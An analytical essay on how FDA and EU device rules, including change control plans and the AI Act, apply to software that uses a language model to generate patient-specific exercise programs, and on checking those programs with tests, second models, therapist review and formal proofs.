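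FDA's definition of serious injury nearly matches the one in IEC 62304, yet the two systems can give opposite results. A drug pump with a mechanical valve that limits the flow could have class A software under IEC 62304, while FDA would ignore the valve and expect Enhanced documentation. Similarly, a splint or a caregiver could lower an exercise program's safety class but not its FDA documentation level.

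The FDA gives 27 examples, and exercise software falls between two of them. Software that delivers behavioural therapy alongside a clinician's treatment needs Basic documentation. A powered exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn over weak or paralysed legs, needs Enhanced documentation because a failure in processing its movement signals could seriously injure the wearer. A generator for seated arm exercises is much closer to the therapy software because it has no motor and a clinician directs the treatment.

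This would change if the company also accepted patients with repaired tendons or a high risk of falling. The company would then have to decide whether a serious injury was "probable". If it was, Enhanced documentation would apply to the whole generator. FDA's approach is therefore similar to classing the generator by its most dangerous prescription, except that a possible injury may not be enough to require Enhanced documentation.

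The two levels differ moderately in what a company must submit. At the Basic level, the company submits a summary of its unit and integration tests and the full procedure and report for its system tests. At the Enhanced level, it also submits the full unit and integration tests and the software design specification. A company at the Basic level still has to keep its design records, and Fulmer and colleagues note that FDA may ask for more during its review.

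At both levels, FDA also expects a history of the versions the company tested, normally ending with the released version. The company must explain any difference between the tested and released software and how it might affect safety. A generator's first customers would use programs generated after the company wrote that explanation.

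## Whether a new prescription counts as a change to the device

The program on a patient's headset may differ from last week's because her therapist wrote a new prescription, or because someone reran the old one, edited the generator or replaced the language model inside it. Regulators' rules for changing a device after release fit some of these four events much better than others.

| Event | Example | What stays the same | What may differ |
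|---|---|---|---|
| New prescription | Therapist 20 lengthens her hold from three seconds to five | The generator | One patient's program |
| Repeat run | A clinic replaces a broken headset and generates the program again from the same text | The generator and the prescription | One patient's program |
| Company edit | Engineers add a sentence to the system prompt | The language model and the prescriptions | Every program generated afterwards |
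| Supplier update | The language model's developer replaces the version that the company tested | Everything that the company and the therapists wrote | Every program generated afterwards |

Editing the function library has wider effects than editing the system prompt, because the library runs on the headset alongside every program. If engineers widened the tolerance in the `hold` function from 20 to 30 degrees, programs written months earlier would start accepting less complete movements, even though their own text hadn't changed.

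### When a software change needs a new FDA submission

FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) quotes the legal test for when a device that reached the market through a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), needs a new one. The manufacturer must submit again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for example through a new design or manufacturing process, or if it is a major change in intended use.

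FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) applies this test to software. Under the 2016 draft, as reported by RAPS, a new submission was likely if a change could cause or alter a hazardous situation, call for a new risk control measure or affect how the device works clinically. It was unlikely if the change only strengthened cybersecurity or returned the software to its last cleared specifications. According to the trade magazine MPO, the draft's wording on risk control measures covered only hazardous situations "that could result in significant harm", which might exclude a strained muscle.

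If the generator is the device, a new prescription easily passes this test because neither the design nor the intended use has changed. If each program is the device, every prescription introduces new monitoring logic, which could create a hazardous situation that the previous program didn't have, such as waiting for a movement the patient can't make. The company would then have to work through FDA's questions for each prescription and keep the answers on file, even if it almost never had to submit anything to FDA.

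If FDA accepted a company's software as exempt exercise equipment, the company would have no earlier notification to renew, but it would still have to document its changes.

### What a predetermined change control plan contains

Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and FDA reviews each plan together with the device. FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and replaced it with FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) the following August. The guidance is nonbinding. The law firm Knobbe Martens describes the same three parts in the August version:

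- The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance that the changed device should achieve.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will control the risks.

One of FDA's examples from 2024 is software that warns intensive care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Under its plan, the false alarm rate must fall significantly, and the software's sensitivity may drop by no more than a set margin. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and releases it. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise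 this without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

A planned change must also keep the device within its intended use. In another example, a company sells software that helps primary care providers assess skin lesions, and its plan allows the software to run on more phones. A version for patients would fall outside the plan because it would bring risks that nobody has assessed. A company whose software generates seated arm exercises probably couldn't use a plan to add standing exercises for people at high risk of falling, for the same reason.

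If a manufacturer doesn't follow its plan, or can't, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can seek its seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself normally requires another submission.

FDA can authorise a plan only as part of a submission that it decides on, so a company can't get a plan authorised for an exempt device. It would also have less need for one.

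### Could a plan cover every future prescription?

FDA's guidance is more flexible than its usual examples suggest, because FDA will also consider changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals or individual patients. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the August version allows both kinds of change within the intended use. For patient-specific changes, the plan should explain which local conditions justify a change and how often changes will occur. FDA also suggests setting boundaries for automatic changes.

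A company could try to fit its generator into this with a single entry: "The generator writes a new program for each prescription within the design envelope." The prescription would be the local condition and the envelope the boundary.

I would expect FDA to resist this entry.

It recommends a "limited number" of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, but this one sentence would cover an unlimited number of programs. FDA also wants planned changes to maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness, and a program for one more patient does not improve the device.

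The required tests fit even less well, because FDA's method is designed for versions that replace one another, while generated programs exist side by side. FDA expects the company to compare a modified device with both the original and the last modified version. If the generator wrote a cube-stacking program for one patient just after a forearm program for another, comparing the two would be meaningless. The impact assessment also has to cover the cumulative effect of all the changes and how each affects the others, but programs on different patients' headsets have no cumulative effect and don't affect one another.

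A plan may also be the wrong document, because the guidance covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. If a prescription within the envelope is ordinary use of the generator, it doesn't belong in a plan. The company would do better to describe the envelope in its original submission, with evidence that programs within it are safe. It could then use a plan to extend the envelope, for instance by raising the weight limit for objects from 500 grams to one kilogram after specified tests.

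No clear precedent settles whether a new prescription counts as a change to the device. FDA encourages companies to discuss a proposed plan with its reviewers before submitting it, which would be sensible here.

### Running the same prescription again

If the generator runs again on the same therapist's text, the patient may get a program with a different rule for when her palm counts as facing up. A repeat run is easy to overlook because neither the text nor the generator has changed.

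Turning off the model's random choices reduces this variation but may not remove it. When a model runs on a supplier's servers, the other requests being processed can cause small rounding differences in its calculations. These can change a word early in a program, which can then change the code that follows.

Repeated runs also give errors more chances to occur. Suppose that 1% of a generator's programs contain an invented condition, and that the headset generates the program afresh before each session. A patient who exercises twice a day for six weeks would use 84 programs. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one faulty program would be 57%:

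1 − 0.99^84 ≈ 0.57.

With a single stored program, the chance would stay at 1%. Errors in repeated runs of one prescription are probably related, so the real difference may be smaller.

FDA's change rules are of little help here because they apply when a manufacturer modifies a device. The practical solution is to store the program and copy it to a new headset. If a therapist deliberately generates the program again, the company should treat the result as a new program, check it like any other, and show her which rules have changed.

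### Edits to the prompt and the function library

Company edits are the closest to ordinary software maintenance, so the company can handle them under the change control of IEC 62304.

A prompt edit is harder to test than a code edit, though. Suppose the engineers add the sentence "Do not check for anything the therapist did not prescribe." If the cleared specifications already ruled out invented conditions, the company could argue that the edit only brings the software back in line with them and needs no new submission. But an engineer who changes a line of code can usually trace which functions use it, while a sentence in the prompt may affect any program the model writes. The model might become too cautious and drop checks that a therapist did want, such as Therapist 15's instruction to keep the elbow on the table.

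The company would therefore have to run a stored set of prescriptions with the old and new prompts and compare the programs. The 40 prescriptions that Kim and colleagues published would be a useful start but are too few. If a new prompt reduced the ten invented conditions in their 398 instructions to five, the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.19). The company would need about 1,800 instructions for each prompt, or roughly 180 prescriptions, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the error rate had halved.

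Library edits need different tests. Engineers can check a new version of `hold` on recorded movements, but they also have to consider the programs already in use. The safest approach is to keep each existing program on the library version the company checked it with, and move it to a new version only after repeating the checks. An urgent safety fix might justify moving all the programs at once.

A plan could cover both kinds of edit if the company describes them specifically enough. The library is ordinary code and the 2025 guidance is about AI, but FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on an earlier version of the guidance, explains that the law allows plans for all types of device.

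### Updates by the model's supplier

A company that uses another firm's language model may have no say in when the model changes. Kim and colleagues compared four models and found that they differed in how well they wrote monitoring logic. Replacing the model can therefore change the monitoring logic even if the company and the therapists change nothing.

A newer model will often be better on average, but it may interpret a particular prescription differently. For example, it might apply Therapist 20's three-second hold to every rotation, where the old model only read the line aloud.

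American law could treat such an update as a change in design. The update could also count as a change in the manufacturing process, which the test for a new submission mentions. That would require regulators to see the generator as a production process, as in IMDRF's proposal for printing devices in hospitals.

In theory, a predetermined change control plan suits model updates well. The plan could allow the company to adopt a new version if, on 2,000 stored instructions, invented conditions were no more common than before and sensitivity fell by no more than two percentage points. FDA's requirement to compare each version with the original as well as the previous one is valuable because, if the company compared each version only with the previous one, five updates could all pass the test while lowering sensitivity by a total of ten points.

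If a new version fails, FDA expects the company to record the failure and not make the change. But if the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may withdraw the old version anyway. Using the new version would deviate from the company's plan, so the company would have to stop generating programs until it found another solution. Patients could continue with their existing programs, which don't need the language model to run.

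To reduce this risk, a company can request a specific dated version of the model instead of the latest one, and negotiate a contract that guarantees notice of updates and a period when both the old and new versions are available. It can run a few test prescriptions every morning to detect unannounced changes. It can also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, which gives it full control over updates, though the model may be less capable.

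Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for companies that build the models into their own systems. However, the act doesn't require them to keep old versions available, and the confidential files that FDA is considering would be voluntary.

### Significant changes under EU device law

In the EU, a company's duties when it changes a device depend on the device's class. A class I manufacturer assesses and documents its own changes. In class IIa, the likely class for the Californian system, the manufacturer must inform its notified body of planned substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices that system covers. For class III devices, the notified body must also approve changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use.

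A new prescription within tested limits would hardly count as a substantial change to the device range. For class IIa products, EU law also lets a notified body examine the documentation of at least one representative device in each category instead of examining every product. The same approach could work for generated programs, although the manufacturer would still need documentation for all of them.

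The term "significant change" is used more narrowly, for older devices that may stay on the market for a transitional period under the previous EU directives if their design and intended purpose don't change significantly. A new generator couldn't qualify. But adding a generator to an app with an older exercise library might end the app's transitional status, and the company would then need to meet the current regulation in full.

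Device identifiers create a smaller problem. EU law requires a new identifier when a new or modified algorithm changes software's performance or safety, while a bug fix needs only a new version number. FDA also requires new identifiers for new versions or models of devices that must carry them. If every generated program were a separate device, the manufacturer might need thousands of identifiers each day. Giving the generator one identifier and each program an internal number would be much more practical.

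### How the AI Act applies in December 2026

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply to medical devices. The original 2024 act set August 2027 as the start date for AI in products that already had their own safety laws. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying that date until August 2028 at the latest.

Parliament approved a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act in June 2026. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) says they keep the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle*, lists a postponed timetable and the removal of double regulation among the deal's main points. Raposo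 (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly give Brussels more time.

For medical devices, the separate reform of the device rules may matter more. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving devices to a part of the AI Act under which most high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but it is not yet law.

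The 2024 text still shows how EU legislators think about changes to AI. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the AI Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A medical device counts as high-risk only if a notified body must assess it, so the dispute over whether exercise software belongs in class I or IIa would also affect its status under the act.

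This definition suits a generator better than FDA's guidance does because it doesn't require planned changes to be few. A new prescription within the envelope is a change the company planned for. An unannounced model update is unplanned, and would be a substantial modification if it made the monitoring too inaccurate to meet the act's requirements.

The act also specifically exempts predetermined changes, but only in systems that continue to learn after release. A generator with a fixed model doesn't learn from one prescription to the next, so the company would have to rely on the general definition.

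### A record for each program

Whichever rules apply, the company has to know which software each patient used. The example below shows what a record of this could contain. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if even one character of the text does.

```
PROGRAM         20418, version 2 (replaces version 1)
REASON          therapist changed the hold from 3 to 5 seconds
PRESCRIPTION    full text, with author and date
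MODEL           supplier, exact dated version, settings
SYSTEM PROMPT   version 14, hash 9f3c...
LIBRARY         version 3.2, hash 41ab...
VISION MODELS   version 8
PROGRAM TEXT    full text, hash c07d...
CHECKS          version of each check, results, warnings
APPROVAL        rules that the therapist confirmed, with date
INSTALLED ON    headset number, start date, expiry date
```

The full program text is the most important entry because it lets the company restore a lost program exactly, even after the supplier has withdrawn the model. If the company recorded only the prescription and the model version, it would have to rely on running the model again.

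The other entries help with investigations. If engineers find that `hold` in library version 3.2 miscounts when the camera misses a few images, they can search for every patient with that version and correct the library. A faulty system prompt is harder to deal with because correcting it doesn't repair the programs already generated with it. The company could find those programs from the record, but it would have to either regenerate them, which might introduce new errors, or correct only the faulty lines.

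Storing the records is not a serious obstacle. At 50 kilobytes per record, 2,000 programs a day would take up about 37 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. Protecting the records is harder because prescriptions contain health information.

### Changes that nobody at the company decides to make

Existing rules assume that someone at the company requests each change. They work well for such changes, although testing a change to a prompt takes more effort than testing a similar correction to ordinary code.

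Regulators can treat a new prescription as normal use of the device, provided that the company has validated the device's operating limits and the software enforces them. A predetermined change control plan is a poor substitute for tested limits.

A repeat run involves no request for a change, so neither FDA's rules nor the EU's deal with it properly. The company can largely avoid the problem by storing each program.

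Supplier updates to the language model are the most serious gap. The rules cover these updates in principle, but assume that a manufacturer can refuse a change that fails its tests. A manufacturer that rents its model may not be able to refuse, so it would have to be ready to stop writing new exercise programs at short notice.

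## Whether a generated program can be checked before the patient uses it

A company's records can show which program a patient used, but not whether it was correct. If the company could check each program quickly and reliably, even the literal reading of the rules would be workable, because a computer could verify and release a new program while the patient was still in the clinic. Otherwise, the company has to rely more on limits that hold whatever the language model writes.

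### What 40 programs can show

At the error rate that Kim and colleagues found, about 22% of ten-instruction programs would contain an invented condition, if every instruction carries the same risk and errors are independent. But one awkward prescription might lead to several invented conditions, and then fewer programs would be faulty. The estimate is also uncertain because the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 1.4% to 4.6% of instructions, so between 13% and 37% of programs could be faulty under the same assumptions.

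All 40 programs ran, but the true failure rate could still be about 7%. If a share p of programs fail to run, the chance that 40 in a row succeed is (1 − p)^40, which is 5% when p is about 7%. The same calculation gives the limits for larger tests.

| Programs checked, with no failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

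If one of the programs fails, the company needs about 4,700 instead of 3,000 to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

These limits hold only if the programs are independent, the test prescriptions resemble the ones therapists will write later, and the generator does not change. The 40 programs were all for one patient profile, so they provide little evidence about other patients.

Whoever checks the programs must recognise every failure. A computer can count programs that don't run, but somebody has to compare the monitoring logic with the prescription to find a condition that the language model invented. At 20 minutes a program, checking 3,000 programs would take 1,000 hours, or about six months for one engineer, who would have to repeat the work for each new language model.

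Even a company that did all this would know only how well its generator performs on average. To protect the patients who would get faulty programs, it has to check each program.

### What a therapist could notice

The therapists in the study never saw the monitoring logic. If a company translated it into plain sentences for them, a careful reader could probably spot most faults.

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, studied about 200 bugs each from Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They translated the faulty programs into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, and two programmers judged that a reader could recognise just over 80% of each model's bugs from the translation. Most of the others involved details of the programming language, such as calling the wrong library function. The largest group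 of recognisable bugs, between 44% and 47%, arose because the request left something open and the model made a plausible guess. A therapist who doesn't write how far the forearm has to turn leaves the same kind of gap.

However, the programmers already knew that each program had a bug. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested people in a position more like a therapist's. Ten marketing and sales professionals with no programming experience read plain-language accounts of eight data analyses by a language model. The researchers had corrected the accounts to match the code. They warned the readers that the AI often made mistakes and promised a bonus to the three who did best. The readers still caught no flaw consistently, and each missed some flaws that could have led to bad decisions. They overlooked missing steps more often than wrong ones.

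Layout made some difference to whether readers caught a mistake. One analysis was supposed to cover a range of prices but tested only one price. Five of the ten readers who saw the account in ordinary paragraphs noticed this, compared with eight of nine in a second group who saw the same kind of account as separate steps.

Therapists would probably be better at checking exercise rules than marketing managers are at checking statistical models, because they are more familiar with the subject. If a therapist had never mentioned the elbow, she would have a fair chance of noticing the rule "The patient keeps her elbow on the table." She would be less likely to notice that the pain warning was missing, but software can find missing text by comparing the program's spoken instructions with the prescription.

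### Asking the therapist instead of making her read

Specific questions may be a better way to check a program than a page of rules. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a system, TiCoder, that has a language model write several versions of a program and looks for inputs on which they give different results. It then asks the user which result is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

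The company could generate three programs from Therapist 20's prescription and run them on stored recordings of forearm rotations. If the programs gave different results for a recording, the company would show the therapist the clip and ask, "Does this count as a completed hold?" She could judge the movement by eye, as she does in the clinic, without thinking about degrees or code. This check would miss any mistake that all three programs shared.

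Yuan and colleagues also had a model question the user about doubtful passages. The share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and the type of task. These results come mostly from simulated users that had access to a correct solution, and the main study with real users had only eight participants. GPT-5.4 asked nearly nine questions per program on ordinary tasks, which may be too many for a therapist with another patient waiting.

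Before the patient takes the program home, the therapist could also watch them go through it once. If the patient deliberately left one or two harmless steps incomplete, as in the study, the therapist would see if the program accepted everything.

A trial run can't reproduce every situation at home. If the program wrongly requires the elbow to stay on the table, and the patient happens to rest it there in the clinic, the program will seem to work until she uses a lower table in her kitchen. The trial run will also skip the instruction for tongs that are too heavy, unless she tests it too.

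### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

Experiments on diagnosis suggest that a clinician's approval is a useful but unreliable safeguard. In the 2025 randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with access to advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and their diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other half's after statistical adjustment. The advice was optional, and about 70% chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

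Apparent evidence can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions before and after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Overall, their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But when the model was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians who saw no support in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The difference is large, but the numbers are small and the researchers didn't assign the supportive sources at random.

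A translated rule could mislead a therapist in a similar way. She might read the rule "The patient holds her palm up for 3 seconds" next to the instruction "Hold each position for 3 seconds" and approve it because the two sentences look alike. The program would then never check the hold with the palm down.

Pathologists resisted wrong advice better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That somewhat understates how often they gave in to wrong advice, because the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists adopted its error with harmful results in 12 of these. But a pathologist can form her own view by looking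 at the slide. A therapist has the advantage of knowing what she meant by her prescription, but she has no independent view of the monitoring logic.

Rare errors are probably harder to catch than the frequent ones in these experiments. If 1% of programs were faulty, a therapist who wrote four prescriptions a day would see one about every five weeks. By then, she might well approve the rules without reading them. Doctors do correct AI output when they see errors often. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of those using AI to write their notes found errors in 10–30% of the documentation, and 41% corrected nearly all of it.

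The company could direct the therapist's attention to the doubtful rules. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial with 72 physicians, again with errors in half the cases. One group saw ChatGPT's advice along with the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the advice. That is about half the loss in the earlier trial, though the trials used different models and aren't directly comparable.

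Under IEC 62304, the therapist's approval could help show that the requirements are right, but it wouldn't verify the code, because she hasn't checked the code against those requirements.

### Tests and second models

Language models now write correct code for most exactly specified problems. GPT-5.5 did so for 97.5% of the competitive programming problems in the benchmark *VeriContest* (2026). The much lower starting scores in the study by Yuan and colleagues came from tasks with looser descriptions, more complicated libraries or difficult finance. Some of those failures came from unfair tests, such as one that expected a particular logging command the request had never mentioned. But a prescription also leaves many details unstated, so contest scores probably overestimate how well a generator would do.

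Scores in common programming languages may not carry over to Scenic either. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyses 86,726 errors that seven models made in four languages, and finds that the types of error differ substantially between languages. It attributes this partly to training data, and models have presumably seen much less Scenic than Python. It covers only programs that failed to compile or stopped with an error, so it excludes programs that run normally with the wrong rule, which was the problem with the ten invented conditions.

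A company could have a model write tests for each program, but each test must specify the correct behavior. If the model that wrote the program wrongly applied a three-second hold only with the palm up, it will probably write a test with the same error, and the program will pass. Lahiri reports that model-written conditions on a function's output caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. The models in that work are several generations old, so current ones should catch more.

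Recordings with answers supplied by people are more dependable. Replaying some holds that are slightly too short and others that are slightly too long would take seconds and need no supervision, as long as the company had already recorded the movements used in the exercise.

A second language model could look for invented conditions by comparing each rule in the program with the prescription. This task is narrower than writing the program. If the second model caught nine in ten invented conditions, the share of ten-instruction programs containing one would fall from 22% to about 2.5%. Some alarms would be false. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, roughly a third of the questions about ordinary tasks led to no change in the code. A therapist could dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds.

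The company should test the assumption that the second model catches nine in ten faults by adding invented conditions to correct programs, such as an elbow check that nobody prescribed. If the second model found all of 300 planted faults, the company could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of faults like those. But real faults may be subtler than planted ones, and two models can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, even if they come from different developers.

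### What a proof would cover

A formal proof covers every possible sequence of movements, whereas testing covers only some of them. An engineer or a model first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A computer then checks each step of a proof that the code meets the specification.

For Therapist 20's hold with the palm up, let a(s) be the vision model's estimate, at time s, of how many degrees the palm is away from facing up. Leaving aside brief interruptions, one property to prove would be:

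If the program reports COMPLETE at time t, then a(s) ≤ 20 for every s from t − 3 seconds to t.

This rules out a program that accepts a two-second hold, whatever the sensor readings are.

Models have become much better at such proofs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (*A benchmark for vericoding*, September 2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27% in Lean, which usually requires more detailed proofs. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, October 2026) reported a system that proved or refuted all 189 tasks in VERINA, a Lean benchmark. The best result in the benchmark's original 2025 paper was 4.9%. The new system runs many copies of an off-the-shelf model, Anthropic's Fable 5, together.

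Given 30 minutes for each, the same system proved only 52.7% of 2,000 harder statements about ordinary programs that a tool had translated into Lean. That is too slow and uncertain for a patient who is waiting to go home. Proving properties of the function library once, before release, would be more sensible. A program generated in a restricted language would then be simple enough for fixed checks to cover most of the remaining properties.

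Writing the specification is now harder than writing the code. GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for 57% of the problems in *VeriContest*, compared with 97.5% for code. It produced code, specification and proof together for only 6.8% of the problems.

A "verified" label can also mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced another team's method with Claude Opus 4.7, and the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark. But about 95% of the accepted programs didn't state what the result should be, so the checker had confirmed only properties such as whether the program would finish. When Vempaty and colleagues used their own method, which requires every proof to refer to a specification, 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

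The property for the hold has a gap like this. A program that never reports COMPLETE satisfies it, because the property only restricts what must be true when the report appears. The patient would keep her palm up until a time limit ended the exercise. In a similar example from Lahiri, experts rated a specification for finding the common elements of two lists as strong, although a program that always returned an empty list would have met it. To close the gap, the company would also require the program to report COMPLETE as soon as the palm has been in position for three seconds.

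Even with that addition, the specification might not be what the therapist meant, because it covers only the palm-up position and she wrote "each position". Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Even after a proof shows that the code meets the specification, the therapist still has to judge whether the specification is right for her patient.

The proof does not cover errors in the camera's estimates either. The property refers to a(s), which is one of those estimates, so if it is off by 15 degrees, the program can accept a palm that is really 35 degrees from facing up. In the Californian study, a proof that removed all ten errors from invented conditions would have raised monitoring accuracy only from 88.4% to 91.0%.

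### What newer models change

A current model would almost certainly write better monitoring logic than the one in the study. A company could run the 40 published prescriptions through it in an afternoon and count the invented conditions. Even if the company found none in 398 instructions, the upper limit on the true rate would be 0.75% per instruction, which allows an invented condition in about 7% of programs. A better model needs a larger test because rarer errors take more programs to measure.

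Using a better model also doesn't supply information the therapist left out. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash differ in price and ability, yet unclear requests caused a similar share of their visible bugs. A stronger model will fill gaps more accurately and can more often detect when a request needs clarification. The company would have to build the software to allow clarifying questions, which the study's generator didn't.

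Newer models probably improve the checking of programs more than the writing of them. A company can now afford to have several models examine every program, run it on hundreds of recordings and ask the therapist about any disagreements, all within an appointment. For seated exercises built from tested functions, this could make invented conditions rare. Such checking is much less convincing for an unusual movement with no recordings, where the therapist's own observation may be the only good test.

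### Finding errors after the first session

Some faulty programs will reach patients, and how soon anyone notices depends on the kind of fault. If the model invents a condition that the patient never meets, the software will report the same instruction as incomplete in every session. In the study, the software wrongly reported about 11% of completed movements as incomplete. If these errors were independent, four in a row would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. With the faulty program, a patient who exercises twice a day would get four in a row in two days, and the software could then alert her therapist.

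The alert wouldn't identify the cause. The patient may be too weak for the movement, or her kitchen may be too dark for the camera. To find out which, the therapist would have to call the patient or watch a recording, but either problem would be worth knowing about. Camera errors also tend to repeat in the same room, so there would be more alerts than the calculation suggests.

When a program accepts incomplete movements, the error is hard to notice because the program's reports look excellent. The patient may practise the movement badly for six weeks before her therapist sees the problem at the next appointment. The company could find such programs by reviewing recordings of home sessions.

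Complaints alone would be a slow way to find faults. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a two-month pilot, 31 physicians used AI to help write 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. Suppose therapists likewise reported 5% of faulty programs. If a company generated 2,000 programs a day and 1 in 1,000 was faulty, it would receive its first report after about ten days on average. It would have about a 95% chance of receiving one within 30 days, by which time about 60 patients would have received faulty programs. A company that generated 40 programs a day would wait 500 days on average for its first report.

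A sudden change in the whole generator would show up much sooner. If a model update raised the rate of invented conditions from 0.25% to 2.5% of instructions, a second model checking 20,000 new instructions a day would flag hundreds more than usual on the first day. The company could then stop generating programs before most of the patients had started theirs.

One good report can also help engineers find other faulty programs. If a therapist reported an elbow check that she hadn't prescribed, engineers could search the stored programs for elbow checks, compare each match with its prescription, and find the other affected patients the same day, including those who hadn't noticed anything wrong.
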